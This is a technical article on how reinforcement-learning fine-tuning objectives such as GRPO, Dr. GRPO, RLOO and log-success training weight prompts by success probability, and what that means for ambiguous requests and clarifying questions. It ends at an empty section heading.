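# Weighting prompts by success probability in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and what happens to ambiguous tasks

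## Prompts, rewards and success probability

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage of language-model training. The model generates answers to a set of tasks, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it mostly to improve a model's mathematics, programming and other reasoning. In a widely used variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the grader is a program that, for example, compares a mathematical answer with a stored reference answer or runs tests on code.

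Under the most common algorithms, a task that the model almost always gets wrong changes the parameters very little. That is often sensible, since a task with no successes may be broken. But these tasks can also include requests that a careful person would respond to by asking a question, giving two answers, or pointing out that something is missing. Whether a model loses anything when training gives such requests little weight depends on the details of the training step.

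### One training step

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil many of the algorithms in use down to one recipe:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set, a prompt being the task or request that the model has to respond to.
2. Let the current model generate several complete responses, or rollouts, for each prompt.
3. Score every rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
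4. Change the model's parameters so that some rollouts become more probable and others less.

In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 8,192 responses per batch.

Step 4 needs a number for each rollout that says how strongly to reinforce or discourage it. This number is the advantage. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, a positive advantage moves the parameters so as to make the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The update then adds to the parameters a small multiple of

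average over rollouts of [ advantage(y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where ∇ log π(y | x), the gradient, is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable.

The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute advantages from rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most popular, takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average reward of all rollouts on the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so before the division each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, turns these into +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 rollouts fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

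A single success in sixteen rollouts is not much better. Without the division, the upward push on the successful rollouts totals 0.94, compared with 3 when four succeed and 4 when eight do. The division narrows this gap but doesn't close it. So even a method with no filter and no explicit rule about difficulty gives less weight to a prompt with few successes, though how much less depends on the training objective.

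### Success probability and pass rate

For a right-or-wrong grader, Davis and Recht write C(x) for the set of responses to prompt x that count as correct. The success probability is the total probability that the model places on that set:

p(x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all y in C(x).

The probability p depends on both the prompt and the model, so it changes during training. It also depends on the grader, because in practice C(x) contains whatever the grader marks correct, which may differ from what a sensible reader would call correct.

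Nobody can compute the sum directly because there are too many possible responses. Training code instead estimates p with the pass rate, the fraction of the prompt's rollouts that succeed. With 16 rollouts, this estimate is coarse. A prompt with p = 0.05 will produce no successes in about 44% of groups of 16, and in those groups it looks the same as a prompt the model cannot solve.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured how much this matters by training a small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) with GRPO on 1,023 mathematics problems. They twice drew up a set of "difficult" prompts, those with a pass rate of 0.1 or less, using 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt. The overlap between the two sets (prompts in both, divided by prompts in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per prompt. They also tested 218 prompts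 that an existing selection rule had discarded because no reward had appeared in training. With 128 fresh rollouts each, the model solved 116 of them at least once, so a pass rate of zero is weak evidence that p is zero.

Some graders give partial credit. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list the possible readings of a question with an answer to each. On ambiguous questions their reward is the share of the valid answers that the response covers, so a response that finds one of two valid answers earns 0.5. To speak of success probability here, one has to choose a cut-off and count a rollout as successful when its reward exceeds it. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, define it this way for any threshold τ:

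p(x, τ) = the probability that a rollout on x earns a reward greater than τ.

The choice of the threshold τ can decide what the model learns. With τ at 0.4, the response that covers one of the two readings succeeds, and adding the other reading gains nothing. With τ at 0.6, only a response that covers both readings succeeds, and the one-reading response counts the same as nonsense. Ramasubramanian and colleagues object to single thresholds because an objective built on one gives no credit for improvements that do not cross it. Their method averages the logarithm of p(x, τ) over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Ordinary training on the average reward also uses every threshold, since for rewards between 0 and 1 the average reward equals the area under the curve of p(x, τ).

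### Four reasons for a low success probability

A task can be perfectly clear and still have a low p because it is difficult. In one puzzle from Heckel and colleagues, the model must combine the numbers 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100, using each at most once, to make 952. One solution is ((100 + 6) × 3 × 75 − 50) / 25. Their model solved about 2.5% of the test puzzles at the start of training and between 74% and 80% by the end, depending on how the algorithm weighted prompts. For tasks like this, a low p reflects the model's current ability, which training can improve.

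Ambiguity lowers p only when the model usually follows a different reading from the one the grader accepts. Saparina and Lapata use the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the two readings call for different queries. They note that standard datasets often store only one query where several are equally plausible. Suppose the stored query limits only the thrillers, and the model limits both genres in nineteen rollouts out of twenty. Then p is at most 0.05, although most of the failed rollouts follow a reasonable reading of the request. If the dataset had stored the other query, the same model could have had a p of up to 0.95.

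Some prompts lack information needed to answer them. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) created such prompts by altering competition problems. In one original problem, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers starting with 1, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The set must be 1 to 69, and the erased number 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem no longer has a single answer, because the integers from 27 to 44 with 37 erased also fit. If the grader still uses 7 as the reference answer, a rollout that points out the missing information fails, while one that assumes, without saying so, that the numbers start at 1 succeeds.

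Finally, the reference answer may be wrong. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) includes an item from a fill-in-the-blank dataset in which Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy because one of them was careless. The dataset labels Amy as the careless one. A grader using that label would mark the sensible answer, Cynthia, as wrong, so a model that reads better would have a lower p.

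Wrong references are common in some training sets. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrected 372 of 600 items they took from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They separate such annotation errors from verifier errors, where the reference is right but the program that compares answers rejects a correct one in another format. They also found mathematics problems that have several valid answers but only one in the reference. Such a problem may have only one reading, so it need not be ambiguous, but its grader will still reject rollouts that give another valid answer.

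The four causes overlap in practice. Zhu and Kang attribute part of the error in database datasets to the ambiguity of ordinary language, so an annotator's "mistake" may be a reading that nobody else would have chosen. Any of the causes can produce two successes in sixteen rollouts, so the pass rate alone does not distinguish them. The failed rollouts are more informative. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the developer Mistral dropped problems on which most sampled solutions agreed with each other but disagreed with the reference, taking this as a sign that the reference was probably wrong. The film request above would show the same pattern, with nineteen rollouts agreeing on a different query from the stored one, even though the stored query is not wrong.

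### Two meanings of "ambiguous"

The word "ambiguous" can confuse readers because some papers use it in a different sense. Heckel and colleagues write that GRPO and similar algorithms "focus on ambiguous prompts", meaning prompts on which the current model has an intermediate success probability. In an earlier study of text classifiers, Swayamdipta and colleagues called a training example ambiguous when the model's probability for the correct label fluctuated substantially from one pass through the data to the next.

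Neither usage concerns what the prompt means. In the sense of Heckel and colleagues, the puzzle about 952 becomes "ambiguous" once the model solves it half the time, although it has only one reading, while the film request, with two readings and a p of 0.05, is not ambiguous. Someone who reads that common algorithms concentrate on ambiguous prompts could easily conclude that they favor unclear requests, when they may give those requests almost no weight. A finding of Swayamdipta and colleagues could be misread in a similar way. On one dataset, training on only the third of the examples with the most fluctuation gave 87.6% accuracy on a separate test set, compared with 86.0% for the full training set. This provides little evidence about the value of requests with two readings.

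From here on, an ambiguous prompt is one with two or more reasonable readings that require different answers, which is close to Saparina and Lapata's definition. A badly posed prompt lacks needed information, contradicts itself or has a wrong reference answer. A hard prompt is any prompt with a low p under the current model, for whatever reason.

### When a low weight matters

If a model's training gives less weight to prompts on which it rarely succeeds, the model might stop learning to ask what the user meant, to set out several readings, or to abstain (decline to answer, for example because information is missing). Whether any of these behaviours is affected on a given prompt depends first on the grader.

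A model given the film request might ask, in one rollout out of fifty, whether the budget applies to both genres. If only the stored query earns reward, that question scores 0, the same as a query that does not run. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when success is the only way to earn reward, a safe fallback always does worse than a long-shot attempt. Giving the prompt more weight would then train the model more strongly to guess the accepted reading, and giving it less would weaken that training. A low weight can keep the model from learning a good behaviour only where the grader would have rewarded it, as some graders do. Arora and colleagues give 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value in between for a fallback such as abstention. Shi and colleagues give "I don't know" a reward of 1 on problems that they have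 made unanswerable and 0 on problems with an answer.

The rewarded response must also appear among the rollouts before training can reinforce it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer "inactive" if the model never generates it, in which case all rollouts fail alike and the prompt only wastes computation. They call it "active" if the model sometimes generates it, in which case training reinforces it. Likewise, if the model never asks a clarifying question, the grader cannot reward one, whatever the prompt's weight. Some algorithms do make failed rollouts less likely even when none succeeded, but this does not favour any particular response in their place.

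The model's behaviour on a prompt can change even when that prompt has zero weight, because all prompts share the same parameters. Yang and colleagues trained a model with half of its reference answers wrong and found that, early on, its accuracy on the mislabelled prompts rose about as fast as on the others. They attribute this to the updates from the correctly labelled prompts. The same effect could harm how the model handles ambiguous requests. If the prompts that keep their weight all have a single answer and a grader that rewards only that answer, the tendency to answer straight away may well spread to requests where the model should ask a question first.

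## How training objectives weight hard prompts

When one rollout in sixteen succeeds, the model gets a smaller push than when eight do. How fast the push shrinks as successes become rarer depends on what the algorithm maximises, and algorithms that differ by a single line of code can maximise different things. Davis and Recht show that several popular ones share a common form. Each of them maximises

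average over prompts of h(p),

where h is some function that rises with the success probability p. By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective is

average over prompts of [ w(p) × ∇p ], with w(p) = h′(p), the slope of h.

Here ∇p is the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest on a given prompt. These objectives differ only in the factor w(p), called the objective weight.

### Percentage points or ratios

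The simplest choice is h(p) = p, which gives every prompt the same weight, w(p) = 1. Training then maximises the average success probability, which equals the average reward when answers are graded right or wrong. This looks neutral because a gain of one percentage point counts the same whether p goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%.

Another choice is h(p) = log p, the log-success objective, with w(p) = 1/p. Here equal ratios count equally, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100%. The two gradients are closely related. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p,

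∇p = p × ∇log p.

Ordinary reward training is the same as log-success training with each prompt's gradient multiplied by p, the model's probability of solving that prompt. A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets a hundredth of the weight it would get under the log-success objective, and one that it solves half the time gets half the weight.

Researchers disagree about which of the two scales deserves to be the standard. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a training method built on log p, treats the logarithm as the principled objective, because ordinary supervised learning also maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Its argument starts from the series

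log p = −[ (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … ].

Keeping only the first term of the expansion of log p around p = 1 leaves p − 1, which has the same gradient as p. On this view, reward training roughly approximates the log-success objective, and does so least accurately when p is small. But Davis and Recht point out that the analogy with supervised learning is exact only when a prompt has a single correct response, and they see no reason to prefer any h(p) to p itself. The choice depends on how much a trainer values raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2%, which algebra can't determine.

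### From the objective to the update

Training code cannot compute ∇p directly, but it can compute ∇log π(y | x) for each rollout. Write g₊ for the average of these gradients over successful responses and g₋ for the average over failed ones. Three steps connect them to ∇p:

1. The success probability is the sum of π(y | x) over the successful responses, and ∇π = π × ∇log π. So ∇p = p × g₊.
2. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients cancel: p × g₊ + (1−p) × g₋ = 0.
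3. Solving for g₋ gives g₊ − g₋ = g₊ / (1−p), and therefore ∇p = p(1−p) × (g₊ − g₋).

An objective with weight w(p) moves the parameters by the effective weight, w(p) × p(1−p), times the difference between the average success and the average failure. Under ordinary reward training, the effective weight approaches zero when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, uses the reward itself as the advantage, so failed rollouts contribute nothing and the update is noisy. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) refines it by subtracting from each reward the average reward of the other rollouts on the same prompt. This reduces the noise without changing the average update, so both algorithms have w = 1.

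GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for right-or-wrong grading is √(p(1−p)). Its weight is therefore 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the slope of its objective, 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht derived this result, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derived it independently in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Statisticians have long applied the same function to measured proportions to make the sampling noise roughly equal at every value of p. This use doesn't explain why the function would be a good training objective, and Davis and Recht say they don't know why it would be.

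Log-success training is also simple to implement. Step 1 above implies that ∇log p = g₊, so an algorithm can sample until it has a fixed number of successes, discard the failures, and train on the average of the successes. Davis and Recht show that this update equals the log-success gradient on average. It can require many rollouts, since a prompt with p = 0.01 needs about 100 for each success.

The table gives the effective weight of each objective at four success probabilities.

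| Training objective | h(p) | w(p) | Effective weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (REINFORCE, RLOO) | p | 1 | p(1−p) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | √(p(1−p)) | 0.0995 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Log-success | log p | 1/p | 1−p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A different learning rate would rescale a whole row, so only comparisons within a row mean much. A prompt with p = 0.01 has 4% of the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5 under expected reward, 20% under GRPO, and about 200% under log-success.

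These formulas describe an idealised version of each algorithm. Thrampoulidis and colleagues assume one update per batch of rollouts. Many implementations make several, in which case GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch can move the model, alters the update. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht find that the larger this constant is, the more GRPO behaves like ordinary reward training.

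### Whether GRPO favours hard prompts

Papers on GRPO appear to contradict each other about how much weight it gives to questions that are too easy or too hard. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives these questions "higher weights". It proposes Dr. GRPO, which omits that division and the division by response length. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, argue the opposite, that GRPO gives such questions "disproportionately small weights". Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, agree with Li and colleagues. They prove that the sizes of the advantages in a group of G rollouts add up to 2G√(p(1−p)), where p is the group's pass rate. In a group of 16, the total is 16 when half the rollouts succeed and about 7.7 when only one does.

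Both sides have the algebra right but use different baselines. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compares GRPO with ordinary reward training, where the objective weight w is 1. GRPO's w is about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5, so relative to reward training it favours the harder prompt by a factor of five. Li and colleagues look at the effective weight, which is the factor on g₊ − g₋, and take equal effective weights as the ideal. GRPO's effective weight is about 0.1 at p = 0.01 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, so by this measure it disfavours the harder prompt by a factor of five. The two ratios are reciprocals because GRPO's objective weight is one over the standard deviation and its effective weight is the standard deviation.

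Li and colleagues' ideal, an effective weight of 1 on every prompt, requires w = 1/(p(1−p)). This is the slope of the log odds, log(p/(1−p)), so the ideal corresponds to maximizing the log odds of success. Davis and Recht note that GRPO would come close to this objective if it divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Dai and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation of the rewards, which for right-or-wrong grading equals 2p(1−p), twice the variance. Their balancing step therefore trains on the log odds, up to a factor of two.

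Someone who switches from GRPO to Dr. GRPO to correct the neglect of hard prompts, because Dr. GRPO addresses "difficulty bias", will make the neglect worse. A prompt with a success probability p of 0.01 gets 20% of the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5 under GRPO, but only 4% under Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues write that Dr. GRPO's weight, p(1−p), mitigates the imbalance. Its values are closer together than GRPO's in absolute terms, but a higher learning rate would offset that difference, and the ratios between them are larger.

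GRPO also gives more weight to very easy prompts, as well as hard ones, than reward training does. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that GRPO's objective weight rises again as the success probability p approaches 1, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time gets the same boost as one it solves 1% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups of rollouts, problems with a pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 24.7% of the total effective weight under GRPO, compared with 13.9% under Dr. GRPO.

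The effective weight is the more useful of the two measures for judging how much a rare success can change the model, because it multiplies a difference between actual responses. But the length of that difference also varies, so two prompts with the same pass rate can have quite different influence. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on several tasks at once, drawing equally from each. In one mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared length of the gradient was up to 33 times larger for basic arithmetic than for the others, even after the model had largely stopped improving at arithmetic. The gradient itself was therefore up to about 5.7 times longer, slightly more than the factor of five that separates p = 0.01 from p = 0.5 under GRPO. Neither rewards nor advantages explained the gap.

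### What happens with eight rollouts

The formulas so far treat p as known, but an algorithm must estimate it from the pass rate of its rollouts. With 8 rollouts, a common number, the chance that none succeeds is (1−p)⁸, which is 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. When none succeeds, GRPO makes no update from the prompt.

Bay and Yearick work out exactly what GRPO does with a single group. Suppose that k of G rollouts succeed, with at least one success and one failure. The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G−k)) / G, and the update from the prompt equals

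σ × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures).

When k of G responses succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ and each failure −(k/G)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Averaging the advantage-weighted gradients over all G responses gives the difference between the mean gradients of successes and failures, multiplied by k(G−k)/(G²σ). Since k(G−k)/G² is σ², this factor equals σ. So although GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its update is still proportional to it. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the factor is σ². For one success in eight, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for four in eight.

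A prompt's effective weight at a given group size is an average over all the groups that might be sampled. The next table gives these weights for groups of 8 rollouts. Its last row is a form of log-success training that Davis and Recht analyse and that needs less compute. The algorithm draws a fixed number of rollouts, averages the gradients of the successful ones, and skips the prompt if none succeed.

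| With 8 rollouts per prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no success | 92% | 43% | 0.4% | about 0 |
| Effective weight, RLOO | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Effective weight, GRPO | 0.026 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Effective weight, average over successes | 0.076 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

RLOO's weights stay the same. Like GRPO, it makes no update from a group without successes, but its updates from the remaining groups are large enough to make up for this on average. GRPO's weights shrink, most of all for the hardest prompts. At p = 0.01, the effective weight drops from 0.0995 to 0.026, which is under 6% of the weight of a prompt with p = 0.5 and not much more than the 4% under ordinary reward training.

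GRPO underweights hard prompts because its group size limits the advantage a successful rollout can receive. If a prompt's true success probability is 0.01, dividing by the true standard deviation would give a success an advantage of √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.9. A single success in a group of 8 gives an estimated pass rate of 0.125 and an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, which is the largest GRPO can assign at that group size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves more generally that, among groups with both successes and failures, the estimated advantage of a correct response is too low on difficult prompts, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the resulting training on hard questions as a slow search for a first success, followed by "capped reinforcement" once successes appear.

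Averaging over the successes also limits the objective weight. With M rollouts the weight is (1 − (1−p)^M)/p, which cannot exceed M. At p = 0.01 and M = 8 it is 7.7, compared with 100 under the true log-success objective. A log-success method therefore gives very hard prompts most of their intended weight only when it draws many rollouts.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt helps, but slowly. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of its large-group weight on a prompt with p = 0.5, but 69 on a prompt with p = 0.05. On Big-Math, they estimate that 44% of problems would give no update in a typical group of 8, 32% in a group of 16 and 17% in a group of 64. These figures include groups in which every rollout succeeds. The model failed all 64 of its recorded attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick count both sets of problems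 as giving no update at any group size. This is a little too pessimistic for the problems the model never solved, since a pass rate of zero does not prove that p is zero, but if p is zero, no objective weight can help.

### An earlier result on vanishing gradients

Researchers knew before most of this work that prompts with nearly uniform rewards teach a model very little. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound that holds for graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones. For any prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

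length of the gradient of the expected reward ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3).

L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how sensitive the model's raw output scores are to its parameters. The right-hand side does not contain the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero whether nearly all responses earn the same poor reward or the same excellent one. For right-or-wrong grading, the identity ∇p = p(1−p)(g₊ − g₋) gives the same result more directly.

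Razin and colleagues then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many inputs whose reward was low on average and almost never varied. In two of these, one on answering questions about stories and one on describing tables, the model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. On those two datasets, the correlation between an input's initial reward variation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training. So reinforcement learning mostly changed the model's behaviour where it already varied, while supervised training changed it more evenly.

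An adaptive optimizer, the standard remedy, did not help. Razin and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the gradient of a whole batch without changing each prompt's share of it, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing. A short phase of supervised training beforehand worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them. A few examples of the desired behaviour can move p away from zero, and reinforcement learning can then raise it further.

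These experiments used PPO, an older algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. GRPO does, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. As p approaches zero, the effective weight falls in proportion to √p instead of p. With small groups, it falls in proportion to p again once successes are rare enough.

### Whether the weights matter in the end

Davis and Recht offer a reason to care less about the choice of h. With a single prompt, every increasing h is highest when p is as high as possible. With many prompts, if the model can reach p = 1 on all of them at once and training finds the best parameters, every increasing h leads to a model that always succeeds. The choice of h may still affect how training gets there. They compare it to the choice between hinge loss and logistic loss, two common ways of penalising a classifier's errors, which both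 favour the same line on data that a straight line can separate perfectly.

The argument assumes that the model can solve every prompt, or in Davis and Recht's words, that it is "expressive enough". This assumption fails for prompts on which p cannot reach 1, and when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. Suppose that a small model can end up in one of two states. In the first it solves an easy prompt 80% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and in the second it solves them 70% and 10% of the time. The first state has the higher expected reward, with an average of 0.41 against 0.40. The second has the higher value under GRPO's objective, with an average of 1.31 against 1.25, and also under the log-success objective. In this case the choice of h determines which model training produces, however long it runs.

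Even when the assumption holds, training may stop long before the model solves every prompt. The simplest case is a model with one adjustable number θ for a single prompt, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and g₊ − g₋ always equals 1. If the learning rates give the three objectives in the first table equal steps at p = 0.5, and each objective follows its exact gradient, p takes about 5.6 units of training time to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under log-success, 20 under GRPO and 54 under expected reward. A training run of fixed length could therefore end with the prompt solved under one objective and its success probability barely changed under another.

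Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 such one-number prompts, taking the starting values of p from Big-Math and using groups of 8. After 150 steps, the mean success probability on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Some of this difference may come simply from GRPO's longer steps, since σ is always at least twice σ². The prompts also shared no parameters, so unlike prompts in a language model, they could not help or hinder one another.

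Results with real models are mixed. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, once with GRPO and once with the factor √(p(1−p)) removed. Without the factor, the share of questions the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it never answered correctly was lower. Dai and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and found almost the same average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, 37.6 and 37.4. They trained on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers, where the model can in principle learn to solve every prompt. An average over such benchmarks is also a poor way to detect changes on the few prompts where the weights differ most.

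## What each weighting teaches about a request with two readings

When a request has two readings and its wording doesn't settle which one the grader will accept, no model can succeed every time. Davis and Recht's argument that the choice of h makes no difference in the end therefore doesn't apply, and different objectives can lead to different final behaviour. A small worked example, which is a calculation rather than an experimental result, shows how different.

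Suppose the request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget appears many times in training. In 70% of cases the stored query applies the budget to both genres (reading A), and in 30% it applies the budget only to the thrillers (reading B). The model cannot see which case it is in, so it must treat them all alike. If it answers A with probability q and B otherwise, its success probability is q on the A instances and 1 − q on the B instances. The two always add up to 1. Training maximises

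0.7 × h(q) + 0.3 × h(1−q).

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) analyses the general case with any number of answers. Its example also uses a 70/30 split, for mathematics problems in which a subtle condition changes the answer 30% of the time.

### Where each objective ends up

Under expected reward, h(p) = p and the formula becomes 0.3 + 0.4q. This is largest at q = 1, so the trained model always answers A.

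For idealised GRPO, h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. Since arcsin √(1−q) equals π/2 − arcsin √q, the formula becomes 0.3π + 0.8 arcsin √q. This also rises until q = 1, so the probability of reading B again falls to zero.

The slope of the log-success objective is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1−q). It is zero at q = 0.7, so the model gives each reading as often as the grader counts it as correct.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trains on a truncated version that keeps only the first T terms of the series for log p. Its objective weight is

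w(p) = 1 + (1−p) + … + (1−p)^(T−1).

At order T = 2, the weight is 2 − p and the slope is 0.7(2−q) − 0.3(1+q) = 1.1 − q. This is positive for every possible q, so the model still always answers A. At order T = 3, the weight is 3 − 3p + p². Setting the slope to zero gives q² − 6q + 4.5 = 0, or q ≈ 0.88, so the model answers B about 12% of the time instead of 30%.

Reading B stays in use only if 0.3 × T is greater than 0.7, because at q = 1 an A instance has weight 1 and a B instance has weight T. A reading that is correct 10% of the time needs order 10, and one that is correct 1% of the time needs order 100. The practical algorithm reaches order N − 1 with N rollouts, so the 1% reading needs 101 rollouts per prompt. Fan proves the corresponding result for many answers and gives an example with five answers that are correct in 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2% of cases. With 8 rollouts, the best policy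 gives the last three almost no probability, although together they are correct 15% of the time. With 64 rollouts, it comes close to the true shares, except that the rarest answer gets 0.8% instead of 2%.

### Why GRPO drops the rarer reading

GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts doesn't preserve reading B, because easy prompts get the same boost. Suppose 6 of 8 rollouts answer A. If the grader rewards A, each A rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each B rollout −1.73. If the grader rewards B, the signs reverse. If it rewards A in seven of the request's ten appearances, training pushes toward A seven times and toward B three times, equally hard each time.

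As the model moves toward A, the B instances become hard prompts, and under expected reward their effective weight shrinks toward zero. The A instances lose weight at the same rate, so B's total weight never exceeds A's. Under log-success, at q = 0.9, a B instance has an effective weight of 0.90 and an A instance only 0.10. Multiplying these by how often each reading occurs gives 0.27 for B and 0.07 for A, so training moves the model back toward B until the two totals are equal at q = 0.7.

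*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) defines a family of objectives that helps separate the effects of GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts and on easy ones. The weight is p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward and γ = 1 gives log-success. In the film example, the best policy satisfies q/(1−q) = (7/3)^(1/γ). With γ = 0.5, the weight is 1/√p, which is almost the same as GRPO's for hard prompts, yet the model still chooses reading B about 16% of the time. So GRPO drops reading B because of the extra weight it gives to easy prompts. The log-odds objective also weights easy and hard prompts symmetrically, and it too ends at q = 1, even though it weights hard prompts at least as heavily as log-success does.

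Maximising the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, 1 − (1−p)², also gives q = 0.7 here, just as the logarithm does. But Fan proves that when there are three or more possible answers, the logarithm is the only objective depending on p alone, up to scaling, that reproduces the true shares in general.

### Adding a clarifying question

Now suppose the model can ask whether the budget applies to both genres, and that asking leads to success with probability a, whichever reading the grader uses. The user may not reply, or the model may still get the query wrong, so a can be below 1.

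Under expected reward, always answering A earns 0.7 and always asking earns a, so asking wins when a exceeds 0.7.

Under log-success, start from the 70/30 mix and move a small share ε of all responses from A to asking. This lowers p on the A instances by (1−a)ε and raises it on the B instances by aε. The objective changes by

−0.7 × (1−a)ε / 0.7 + 0.3 × aε / 0.3 = (2a − 1)ε,

which is positive when a exceeds 0.5. The shares cancel, so the threshold would still be 0.5 if the grader wanted A in 99% of cases. Expected reward would then require a to exceed 0.99. Once a passes 0.5 in the 70/30 example, the best policy stops answering B directly. It asks with probability 0.3/(1−a) and otherwise answers A, so it asks 75% of the time at a = 0.6 and always from a = 0.7.

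For idealised GRPO, always answering A scores 0.7π and always asking scores 2 arcsin √a, so asking is better only when a exceeds sin²(0.35π), about 0.79. No mixture of the two scores higher than the better one. Even when asking is better, the model may not learn to ask. At a = 0.8, a model that chooses only between A and asking ends up always answering A if it starts out asking less than about 41% of the time.

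| Training objective | Best share of A, if the model cannot ask | Requests answered as intended | The best policy includes asking when a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |
| GRPO, idealised | 100% | 70% | 0.79 |
| Truncated log-success, order 2 | 100% | 70% | 0.54 |
| Truncated log-success, order 3 | 88% | 65% | 0.50 |
| Truncated log-success, order 7 | 72% | 59% | 0.50 |
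| Log-success | 70% | 58% | 0.50 |

If a = 1, the model can succeed on every instance by asking, and asking is optimal under all these objectives. Davis and Recht describe this situation in their argument.

Expected reward comes closest to the usual way of deciding whether to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares the expected utilities of the possible actions, with switch points where two actions have equal utility. With a = 0.9, asking is better unless one reading accounts for more than 90% of cases. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) also applies a penalty to each question and measures the question's benefit through the answer that follows. A penalty of 0.1 would raise the expected-reward threshold in the film example from 0.7 to 0.8.

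### How much depends on the assumptions

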